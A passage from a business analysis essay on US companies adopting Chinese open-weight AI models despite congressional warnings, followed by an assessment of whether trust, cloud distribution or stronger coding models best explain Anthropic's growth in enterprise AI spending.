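These purchases fit the argument about cautious buyers better than they seem to. A company that downloads a model needs no contract with its developer, so it can skip most of the questions about the supplier's finances, data terms and survival. If Alibaba closed tomorrow, Airbnb's copy of Qwen would still work. Running the model in the United States also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledged. All three companies employ many engineers who can compare models.

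The committees warn that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and a buyer can't rule out such a flaw by checking a few thousand summaries. A supplier's reputation ought to matter most for risks that tests miss, yet the companies accepted this one in return for lower costs.

The report compares US companies' use of Chinese AI models with earlier purchases from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying because the equipment was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' fear that removing the models could also take years and cost billions. DoorDash, however, estimated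 that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

Both committee chairmen want a national effort to build American open models, and they chose companies that would illustrate the problem. Their cases show that low prices can outweigh official warnings, but not how often they do. Fear of blame may also grow now that Congress has named the companies. A manager who downloads Qwen in 2027 to save money, as managers did in 2025, may have to explain why their employer ignored a published warning.

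### Why Anthropic grew so quickly

People usually give one of three explanations for Anthropic's rise: trust in the company, distribution through cloud providers, or better models for coding.

The best evidence that trust influenced companies' choice of provider comes from 2024. In the Menlo survey that Willison quotes, companies that moved to a new language model cited security and safety most often (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). A year later, in the figures reported by heise, performance was the most common reason (61%), and only 22% cited security and compliance. Anthropic's share rose in both periods, so trust may have helped early on but not been necessary later.

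Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses also rose after its dispute with the Pentagon became public, though the dispute should have damaged trust. But Kitson reports that Kharazian partly blamed weak demand for Anthropic's expensive Fable model on strict data storage requirements. The company had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days. This suggests that buyers respond more to specific terms than to a general reputation for safety.

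The evidence for distribution is stronger. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙. Anthropic paid the two companies about 16 cents of every dollar sold this way. In its filing, Anthropic said that no single company could easily copy the reach of its cloud partners.

But Anthropic's direct sales also grew fast. If its total revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, as 龙 reports, sales through the clouds grew about 18-fold and direct sales about ninefold. Distribution can speed up this growth, but it can't be the whole cause. Google sells its own models on one of the largest clouds, yet by Menlo's figures its share of spending on model access fell from 21% to 9% in a year. OpenAI also had the support of Microsoft's sales force from the start.

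How the two labs count these sales slightly affects the comparison. Anthropic records the full price of a sale through a cloud company as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a marketing expense. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Subtracting the cut would lower Anthropic's 2025 revenue by less than 8%, so the accounting method can't explain a rise from 12% to 55% of the market.

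Coding models best explain the timing of Anthropic's rise. Menlo dates the rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and estimated that by mid-2025 Anthropic had 42% of the market for code generation and OpenAI had 21%. The executives in the a16z survey also credited the rapid improvement of Anthropic's models, although a16z would have preferred a different answer. Menlo also says the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 made it practical to leave long tasks to agents, and traffic from agents on OpenRouter tripled within a week.

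Anthropic gained mostly by winning new work rather than by getting companies to switch provider, much as Microsoft did in the cloud. In heise's figures, only 11% of companies had changed provider in the previous twelve months, while two-thirds had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider.

OpenAI's growth as its products improved is further evidence for this explanation. Trust and distribution usually change slowly, but in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers, which Kharazian linked to its latest products appealing to developers. In October, spending on OpenAI's tokens rose by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's rose by 0.5%.

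Cloud distribution probably made Anthropic's better models easier to buy, particularly for large companies with existing cloud commitments. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and entered the market even later, may now be taking the same path. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects it to become a serious third competitor because it, too, is strong in coding and has a lot of computing power.
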